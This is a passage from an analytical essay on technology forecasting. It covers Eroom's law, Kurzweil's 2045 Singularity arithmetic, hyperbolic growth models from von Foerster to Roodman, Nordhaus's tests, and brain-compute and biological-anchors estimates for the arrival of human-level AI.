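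Over the same decades, the tools of drug research improved greatly. Scannell and colleagues estimated that chemists became able to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing them against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell compares these gains with Moore's law and notes that sequencing improved even faster.

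The 2012 article offers four explanations for the decline. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. If old songs were free and people never tired of them, a new song would sell only if it were better than the Beatles. Old drugs do become cheap when their patents expire, and they keep working, so each success makes the next useful drug harder to find. This matters most for common conditions such as high blood pressure, which already have good treatments.

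Regulation is another cause. Regulators tighten testing requirements after drugs harm patients, and they rarely relax them later. Companies also tended to respond to competition by adding staff and projects, which raised spending whether or not it produced more drugs.

The last explanation bears most directly on cheap genomic data. Drug companies used to test chemicals on animals or tissue and look for useful effects, but they moved toward choosing a single protein that seems to cause a disease and screening huge numbers of molecules for one that acts on it. According to Yao's (2021) summary of the argument in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, they did this while their understanding of disease was still incomplete. Fast, cheap screening helps little if the protein turns out not to matter in patients.

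Scannell has since put more weight on how well laboratory models predict what a drug will do in people. Where the models were good, as for bacterial infections, researchers found effective drugs long ago and had less reason to keep looking. Many of the remaining diseases, such as Alzheimer's, have poor models. On this account, faster testing mostly produces more candidates that will fail later, at much greater expense.

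Arithmetic shows why cheap data helps so little. Suppose that a quarter of the cost of each approved drug goes to laboratory research and three quarters to clinical trials, including the trials of drugs that fail. If the laboratory work became free, the cost per approved drug would fall by only 25%. If twice as many candidates succeeded in trials, that cost would fall by half. In 2021 papers that Scannell discusses, Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano similarly concluded that a lower failure rate in clinical trials is worth more than faster or cheaper discovery.

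These explanations are hard to separate because all four causes operated during the same decades. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, since cheaper sequencing removes none of them. It can help a company choose which protein to target, as it did for PCSK9, but the company still has to compete with older drugs and satisfy regulators.

In 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and two co-authors reported that the decline described by Eroom's law had ended around 2010, and that the number of drugs per billion dollars had since risen somewhat. Genetic evidence may have contributed by helping companies choose better targets, but companies also turned toward rare diseases, which have fewer existing treatments to beat. Even if genetics caused much of the improvement, the gain was tiny compared with the fall in sequencing costs.

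### Why some of the dates were better

| Technology | Trend | Threshold | Linking assumption | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Playing strength, 45 points a year | The champion's rating, 2800 | The stronger player wins matches | Early 1997 | May 1997 |
| Go champion | Speed of search | Not known | Deep Blue's method works for Go | By 2017 | 2016, by another method |
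| $1,000 genome | Cost of sequencing | $1,000 | None needed | 2012 to 2028, depending on the data | Around 2019 |
| Genomic medicines | Cost of sequencing | None given | Knowing the genes leads to drugs | From about 2015 | A few drugs by 2015, but no general fall in the cost of new drugs |

The best forecasts for chess and Go extrapolated from how well computers had played in the past. In chess, the price of computing was a reasonable substitute for that record, because Thompson had measured how many rating points a program gained when its computing power doubled. No one could similarly convert computing prices into Go strength in 1997, or sequencing costs into new medicines in 2000. A forecaster in 2000 would have done better to ignore sequencing and extrapolate the number of new drugs developed per billion dollars, which correctly implied that drugs would cost more to develop in 2010.

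Even with the right measure, a forecast depends on the rate of progress staying steady. The genome forecasts used the right measure but missed by years because the rate changed twice. Chess ratings, by contrast, rose at a similar pace for decades, through several generations of hardware and software, and Kurzweil extended the trend by less than five years.

Chess was also easier to predict because IBM was willing to pay for whatever computing the match required, so the date did not depend on when ordinary customers could afford it. Drug companies spent heavily too, but they lacked knowledge about disease, and spending more on the same methods did not provide it.

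These four cases can't provide a success rate. Chess and the $1,000 genome are famous partly because the goals were clear and people eventually reached them, while Eroom's law is famous because it is the reverse of Moore's law. Failed forecasts that drew little attention are much harder to find. The genome hindcasts were also calculated after the event, and a forecaster in 2007 who knew about the new sequencing machines might well have chosen an earlier date than 2028.

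## Does an exponential curve contain a date for the Singularity?

An exponential curve does not by itself give a date for the Singularity. Kurzweil gets 2045 by choosing a level of computing and finding the year when the trend reaches it, and other levels on the same trend give dates from the 2030s to the 2080s or later. A hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises with its size, becomes infinite on a particular date. The best-known forecast of this kind predicted that the world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when it was actually about 8.33 billion.

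### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* compares the computing power that the world buys each year with the power of all human brains. AI Impacts reconstructed it from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, up to ten times as much as when Kurzweil wrote. One year's spending will therefore buy:

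($10^12 ÷ $1,000) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains is also 10^26, or ten billion people at 10^16 each. He expects $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. A year's spending of $10^12 would then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of humanity, and he places the Singularity at that point.

Kurzweil rejected the earlier date because he thought events in the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the transformation should come at a billion times human capacity rather than when machines match it. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, but that would give the latest year for the transformation, not the most likely one. Kurzweil's range for the computing capacity produced each year in the early 2030s runs up to 10^29. At that level, the machines built in a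 single year would have a thousand times humanity's capacity, more than a decade before 2045.

Kurzweil's best answer is in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew at the same rate from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this growth changed how people lived. Smooth growth can therefore have sudden consequences when it reaches what Kurzweil calls "transformative levels".

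The Arpanet example shows that thresholds exist, but it does not help locate the Singularity. Tens of millions of nodes mattered because so many people could then reach each other, not because of anything in the curve itself. The closest counterpart in Kurzweil's calculation is the point where machines match human brains, and the Arpanet example gives no reason to wait for a further factor of a billion.

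The factor has also changed. In 2011 IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* reported Kurzweil's view that our civilization will have expanded its intelligence a billionfold by 2045. The publisher's description of his 2024 book gives a millionfold enhancement by the same year. On a fixed trend, a threshold a thousand times lower would be reached ten doublings sooner, yet the date didn't move. Slower progress could have canceled the lower threshold, or the two figures may measure different things. Either way, deriving 2045 from the millionfold figure requires a new calculation.

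### What a billionfold requires

A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, or 51 years at the 1.7-year doubling time in Epoch AI's spending data. Kurzweil claims that yearly production will match all human brains in the early 2030s. The table uses 2032 as that date and shows when production would reach higher multiples. Reaching a billion times all human brains in 2045 would require a doubling time of 5.2 months.

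| Yearly production, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.2 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2042 | 2049 | 2057 |
| A million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2066 | 2081 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2083 | 2106 |

The starting year is optimistic. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second, ten doublings short of 10^17. At 1.7 years per doubling, it would buy 10^17 in about 2040, and every date in that column would be eight years later.

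More spending would bring the dates forward, but not by much. If the world spent $10 trillion a year on computing instead of $1 trillion, it would reach each multiple 5.6 years earlier at the 1.7-year rate. Ten trillion dollars is already a large part of the world economy, so spending can't grow tenfold many more times.

Kurzweil expects the growth rate itself to rise. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says that information technologies will be a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times more powerful within 25. The millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or one a year. The further thousandfold increase takes ten doublings in five years, or one every six months. His figures lead to 2045 only if growth accelerates in this way, but the doubling time has lengthened since the late 1990s.

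AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares people with the computers produced in one year, when he should count all the computers in use. The difference is minor, as AI Impacts suggests. If computers last five years and production doubles every 1.7 years, the computers in use have about 2.6 times the capacity of the latest year's production. Counting them all moves each date a little over two years earlier, which is small compared with the 51 years between a multiple of one and a multiple of a billion.

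### Why an exponential has no special point

Kurzweil could have avoided choosing a multiple if the curve itself had a turning point. An exponential does not have one, and the proof takes one line. Write the curve as f(t) = A × e^(kt). Its value s years later is:

f(t + s) = A × e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × f(t)

The factor e^(ks) is the same for every t, so sliding the whole curve s years to the left is the same as multiplying it by a constant. This changes only the numbers along the vertical axis. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't single out any year.

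People nevertheless see a bend, often called the knee, where a flat curve seems to take off. Suppose a chart ends in year T and its top edge is at the curve's final value. If the doubling time is D, the height of the curve in year t, as a fraction of the chart, is:

2^(−(T − t)/D)

If an exponential curve is plotted on a linear scale that ends at the curve's final value, the fraction of the chart's height it reaches at any date depends only on the doubling time and the number of years left before the chart ends. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, the curve is at a tenth of the chart's height 5.6 years before the end and at half the chart's height 1.7 years before the end. A chart that ends in 2026 therefore seems to take off around 2020, and a chart of the same trend that ends in 2000 seems to take off around 1994.

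Steve Jurvetson wrote that anyone who plots the curve again five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years. The blogger amitp (2005), in *Singularity is near*, noticed the same thing ten pages into Kurzweil's book and could find no one but Jurvetson who had mentioned it.

A stricter definition of the knee has the same problem. One could define it as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees. If one year is as wide on the page as u units are tall, that happens when:

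t = (1/k) × ln(u / (kA))

Compressing the vertical axis by a factor of a thousand makes u a thousand times larger and moves the knee ten doublings later, or 17 years at one doubling every 1.7 years. The knee's date therefore depends on the chart's scale, even for the same computer data.

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes a similar point with a bank account that takes about 70 years to double. The account grows exponentially, as most countries' economies do over the long term, and nobody expects it to reach a singularity. Computing per dollar doubles far more often, but its curve has the same shape apart from the time scale.

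The proof does not apply directly to Kurzweil's accelerating version, which is a different curve. A simple formula for it is f(t) = exp(a × e^(bt)), whose growth rate is ab × e^(bt). This rate is itself an exponential, so the proof applies to it, and the rate rises forever without passing any special value. The curve also stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil does not claim otherwise. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, a finite number that would seem infinite to people today.

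An S-curve, by contrast, does have a special point, the midpoint, where it climbs fastest. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that growth in nature always follows S-curves and that exponentials are only their early stages. If so, the curve for computing does contain a date, but it marks when progress starts to slow. A forecaster can't read that date from the early data, because an S-curve far below its limit looks almost exactly like an exponential.

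### Kelly's objection and the replies to it

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly argued that if the Singularity is the place where an exponential chart becomes almost vertical, then it is wherever the chart happens to end. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was about to happen, and that people in 3006 will be able to do the same. Drawings by Philip Winston illustrate this. In the first, the curve becomes vertical in 30 years. The next extends the curve by ten years, and the part that had been vertical is almost flat.

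Kelly also criticized Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, it implied that events were already following each other infinitely fast.

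Much of this pattern is built into the chart. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the first one. An event a thousand years ago can be followed by a gap of at most a thousand years, and an event ten years ago by a gap of at most ten. So the gaps have to shrink toward the present, whatever year the chart is made. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, therefore describes the chart as a countdown to the present rather than an exponential trend.

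Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then the forecaster has to show that new technologies will keep the trend going. He is right, and Kelly confused the two kinds of chart when he wrote that exponential growth is a straight line on log-log axes. But Kurzweil's correction also means that the countdown chart can't be used to date the Singularity. He said he used it only to show that change had accelerated, and it is weak evidence even for that, because the way the chart is built makes the gaps shrink.

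Kurzweil largely agreed with Kelly on the main point, accepting that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which outsiders cannot see, where density is large but not infinite. The comparison helps justify the name, but it makes a date harder to defend because how far ahead people can see depends on the people and presumably changes gradually as they approach the Singularity.

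A reader of Kelly's newsletter offered a better reply. In a phase transition, the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, so the rate of change doesn't need to be special at any point. Water on a stove, for example, warms steadily and then boils. This is a good reason to think that a Singularity could happen on a smooth curve. But people found the boiling point by watching water boil, and couldn't have found it from a graph of the temperature. Nobody has yet observed such a transition in computing.

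### Growth that does contain a date

A growth formula can contain a date if the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. The simplest example is:

dN/dt = aN², which gives N(t) = 1 / (a × (t₀ − t))

The value becomes infinite in the year t₀ because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the next 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Shifting the curve in time moves t₀, and no change to the vertical axis can move it back. A forecaster can therefore estimate t₀ from past data without choosing a threshold.

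In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois did this for the number of people in the world. They argued that animals compete for limited food, so crowding slows their growth, but humans communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might then improve its living conditions and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

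N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by 7%, across two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the paper set doomsday for Friday the 13th. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster supposedly picked his birthday for the date. Time reported in 1960 that he did not really expect the population to become infinite.

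The date also seemed to become more certain as evidence accumulated. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The world had 8,300,678,395 people on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections. Joseph Chamie, a demographer, puts growth at roughly 190,000 people a day in *Population Earth* (2026), so there were about 8.33 billion by 13 November. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July, and the gap between the two July estimates is larger than the growth from July to November.

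| Date | Population by the 1960 formula | Population by UN figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.33 billion |

The forecast looked good for more than thirty years. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Others, including IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), say population began to fall short of the formula around 1993.

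The growth rate was a much earlier warning. It peaked at 2.1% a year between 1962 and 1965, according to a UN Population Fund official quoted in The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th*. Under the formula, the rate should have kept rising, to 2.1% by 1980, 3% by 1994 and 10% by 2017. The real rate was too low from 1980 at the latest, but the population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and took more than a decade to fall back to the predicted level. Anyone who checked only population size in 1990 would have thought the forecast was on course.

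The fit failed because people in richer societies began to have fewer children in the twentieth century, whereas for most of history better technology had let people raise more. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing by 0.83% a year in 2026, because people also live longer and far fewer children die, although von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that halving the birth rate would stop growth. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

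### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following the hyperbolic curve, but economic output might still follow one, because richer people can invest in research even if they have fewer children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, the series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which assumes four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

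Roodman explains the acceleration with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, which triples all its inputs in the next generation and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates because everyone can use an idea at once, whereas only a few people can use a machine at a time.

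He also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, hoping to make infinite output possible but not inevitable. It remained almost certain in the model. Starting from 2019, the median year for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Those figures account for random shocks and errors in estimating the model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

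Roodman also tested the model on 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among many simulated histories. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly from high to low. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top tenth of the simulations, because the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. At all four dates since 1990, output was low compared with the simulations.

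Roodman's fitted curve already looks too steep. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. But two points he reads off the curve, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, imply that annual growth should have been more than 6% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. The population formula had the same problem by 1980, when the population was no longer growing fast enough to match it.

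The cause may also be the same. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by one of his colleagues, argues that new ideas get harder to find, so a steady flow of them requires more and more people looking. Growth could accelerate while more output led to more people, but would at best stay steady once it no longer did. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the fall in birth rates to explain both the acceleration over ten thousand years and the constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. The hyperbolic curve would then return only if something replaced the missing people, and Roodman considers AI the most likely candidate.

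Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that something the model leaves out will matter before then, not as a forecast. New ideas take time to spread, so real growth happens in steps and can't become infinite, although the numbers could still get very large. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output rose steeply and then collapsed. On this reading, the date from a hyperbolic fit is roughly the latest time at which the fit could stop working. Von Foerster's formula failed about thirty years before its date.

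### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, and asked what economic statistics would look like as it approached. He estimated that the cost of a computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This does not mean that the economy as a whole will speed up, because electronic output can't replace goods such as food, and producing most things still takes labor, energy and materials.

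In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when their relative prices change. The growth rate of output is:

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × n

Here K is the stock of information capital, such as computers and software, A is its productivity, n is the growth rate of the labor force, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks toward zero as computing gets cheaper, because computers do their part of the work for almost nothing and labor limits output. If the elasticity is above one, α rises toward one, the economy becomes information capital producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

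Nordhaus simulated this case with a constant labor force, an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity of capital rising by 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, because output was enormous even though labor's share of it was tiny.

He considered demand separately. If people spent an ever larger part of their income on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, overall growth would rise toward the rate in those industries. American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929 show the reverse, with a small drag on growth of about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift in spending could not make growth unlimited, so his main tests concern production:

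| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Close to one, and the data can't settle which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerating | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but far off |
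| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly from 1960, then stayed almost constant | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but far off |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

He extended the trends for the two positive signs. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. At the pace since 2000, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. At the slower pace since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, reaching 80% would take roughly 200 years. Information capital would not dominate the capital stock within a century. He concluded that the Singularity is not near.

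Nordhaus chose 20% as his threshold, just as Kurzweil chose a billion, but the choice affects Nordhaus's date less. On Roodman's curve, growth passes 20% a year around 2038, 30% around 2041 and 100% around 2045. In the late stages of Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes about seven years to rise from 20% to 30%. Replacing a billion with a thousand in Kurzweil's calculation moves his date by 34 years at the 1.7-year doubling time. A threshold for the growth rate gives a fairly definite date if that rate is rising steeply, but on a plain exponential the growth rate never changes, so every threshold is equally arbitrary.

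The tests have limits as a warning system. Nordhaus's data end in 2014 or 2015, too early to show any economic effect of recent AI, and his straight-line projections of the capital share assume that the change does not accelerate. Nordhaus's 2021 journal article uses a somewhat different list of tests, including whether wages are growing faster and whether capital is getting cheaper. According to a summary in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, wage growth was slowing and the price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly.

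Participants in that discussion disagreed about how much weight to give the tests against Roodman's model. One thought that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and made strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy. The same commenter noted that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, a pattern Roodman had left out to keep his model simple. Since there had been some 40 years of relative stagnation, the commenter expected a delay of at least 20 to 40 years, which would move Roodman's median from 2047 to between 2067 and 2087.

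## Can the cost of computing date human-level AI?

The price of computing cannot by itself predict when human-level AI will arrive. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, equivalent to 20 to 30 years of falling prices. Cheaper computing also accounts for only about a third of the recent growth in the computing used to train AI systems. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that also allowed for bigger budgets and better algorithms. Its median date was 2052, which now looks late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed.

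### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec and Kurzweil both used the brain's computing power as the threshold for human-level AI. In 1988 Moravec estimated it at 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and strong AI to arrive then, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Supercomputers had that speed by 2008, but strong AI did not follow. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate to 10^14 and was waiting for a $1,000 machine to reach it. Kurzweil used 10^16, or 10^19 for a detailed simulation of the brain.

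The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method adds up the computing needed to model learning and the electrical signals between neurons, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith argued that the brain's other signaling processes would not add much to this estimate. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

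The table turns these estimates into dates. It starts from the roughly 10^14 operations per second that $1,000 bought in 2023 and uses the two doubling times from Epoch AI's data on chip prices.

| Estimate of the brain's computing power | Operations per second | $1,000 buys it, doubling every 1.7 years | $1,000 buys it, doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988); bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 2017 | 2015 |
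| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 2040 | 2048 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 2051 | 2064 |

Carlsmith's range alone covers 23 years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one. The dates are rough because each author uses "operation" in a slightly different sense.

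*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates how much computing it would take to copy a particular brain in software, which depends on how much detail the copy needs. A network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the electrical behavior within each neuron 10^22, and a simulation of individual molecules 10^43. The paper projects that a $1 million computer would reach these levels in 2019, 2033 and 2111 at the earliest. The first date was too early, since $1 million bought only about 10^17 operations per second in 2023. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, and the choice affects the date far more than any plausible error in the price trend.

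All these figures are for running a mind, but someone has to create it first. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which was far below human level, took about 10^23 operations to train. A machine with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would have needed about three years to train it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra therefore based the threshold on the computing needed to train an AI system rather than to run one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), concerns transformative AI (TAI), which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model has four parts.

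Cotra's forecast starts with the amount of computing a developer would need to train a human-level AI system using the methods of 2020. She estimated this from six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Three assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain, and differ in how long the network must work on a task before it learns whether it succeeded. Another is based on the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and one uses the size of the genome to estimate the size of the network. The last and highest is based on all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the six anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into a single probability distribution. Its median is about twelve orders of magnitude more computing than was used to train GPT-3.

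Better algorithms then lower the requirement. She assumed that it would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

The other two parts determine how much computing a developer can afford. Cotra expected computing per dollar to double every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years until 2040. After that, it would grow more slowly, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy.

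For any year t, the model multiplies these together:

effective computing = spending × computing per dollar × 2^((t − 2020)/h)

Here h is the halving time of the requirement. In 2025, for example, $1 billion at her original price of 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 operations. If h is 2.5 years, better algorithms make these equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 operations with 2020 methods. The probability that TAI is affordable that year is the share of the requirement distribution below this figure.

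*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. This range is much better than a single year because it reflects the uncertainty about the threshold. These are probabilities that enough computing will be affordable, so using them to date human-level AI requires assuming that someone will then use that computing to build the system. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

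The odder anchors attracted the most ridicule but hardly affect the median. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days gives almost the same dates. Shifting the whole distribution, however, changes the dates a great deal. Someone who thinks TAI needs a million times less computing than Cotra estimated will get a very early date from the same trends.

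### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky rejected the entire approach. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third, and either gap is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

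He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

Yudkowsky also expected a skilled designer to need less computing than a brain does. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A computer can imitate parallel work by doing the steps one after another very quickly, but a slow parallel machine can't generally imitate a long sequence of steps. By his figures, brains also use about half a million times as much energy for their computation as the thermodynamic minimum. These are good reasons to think that AI could need less computing power than the brain has. But as Yudkowsky argues, a forecaster can't use them to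 work out how much less, or when anyone will know enough to build such a system.

The history of these forecasts supports him. Human-level AI did not arrive when computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and later forecasters raised the threshold. Yudkowsky says that Cotra's proposal would use about ten trillion times as much computing as the single brain on which earlier forecasters based their estimates.

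Defenders of the report replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. She did not claim that engineers would copy the brain or evolution, and her estimates of computing were only one input to an overall view of timelines. Her model also accounts for growing knowledge by lowering the computing requirement as algorithms improve. This answers only part of the objection, because a steady halving time can represent gradual improvement but not the kind of discovery Yudkowsky expected, which would make the old estimate irrelevant.

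As of 2026, no such discovery has happened. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has improved much as Cotra's model supposed, through more computing and better algorithms, whose value researchers can express as a multiple of computing. This is fair evidence for the trend in her model. The threshold is untested because nobody has yet built the system whose computing requirement she estimated.

The essay also credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for expecting an earlier date than Cotra's median. Deep learning might succeed sooner, or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better in the meantime.

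The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's model essentially restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, even a simulation of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the required level of computing is reached. That defense works better for early dates than late ones, because a forecast for 2030 depends on the price trend lasting only a few more years, while a forecast for the 2080s depends on it lasting more than another half century.

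### What forecasters made of the inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, estimated the risks of various catastrophes. Some of the questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into it. Computing per dollar here means the total number of operations a dollar buys, not operations per second.

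| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 operations in 2025 (her 2022 update) | 7 × 10^17 operations in 2024 |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computing required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

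With these inputs, the median date for TAI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that TAI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Hadshar also tried the fast and slow ends of the superforecasters' estimates, which gave dates of about 2065 and some time after 2100.

Assumptions about spending made the most difference. If spending doubled every 8.4 years, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Many of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra instead worked backward from what companies would pay for a system that could transform the economy.

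The prices differ partly because Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get, while forecasters in the tournament were asked about retail prices. Some forecasters also relied on old data without realizing it and predicted that future computing would cost more than it already did.

By 2023, estimates of computing per dollar already exceeded both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters', though Cotra's was closer. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters expected for the largest run of 2024. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, where they expected faster progress than Cotra did, although their question covered only image recognition.

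Hadshar made a similar comparison with a newer model from Epoch AI, which gives a median of 2036 under its default settings. In that model, spending on training grows by 34% to 91% a year, whereas the superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%.

Most of the superforecasters probably did not accept the model, so 2090 should not be read as their own view. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to TAI by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They gave 3% to growth that fast by 2100, which is inconsistent with their 2070 answer, since the probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070.

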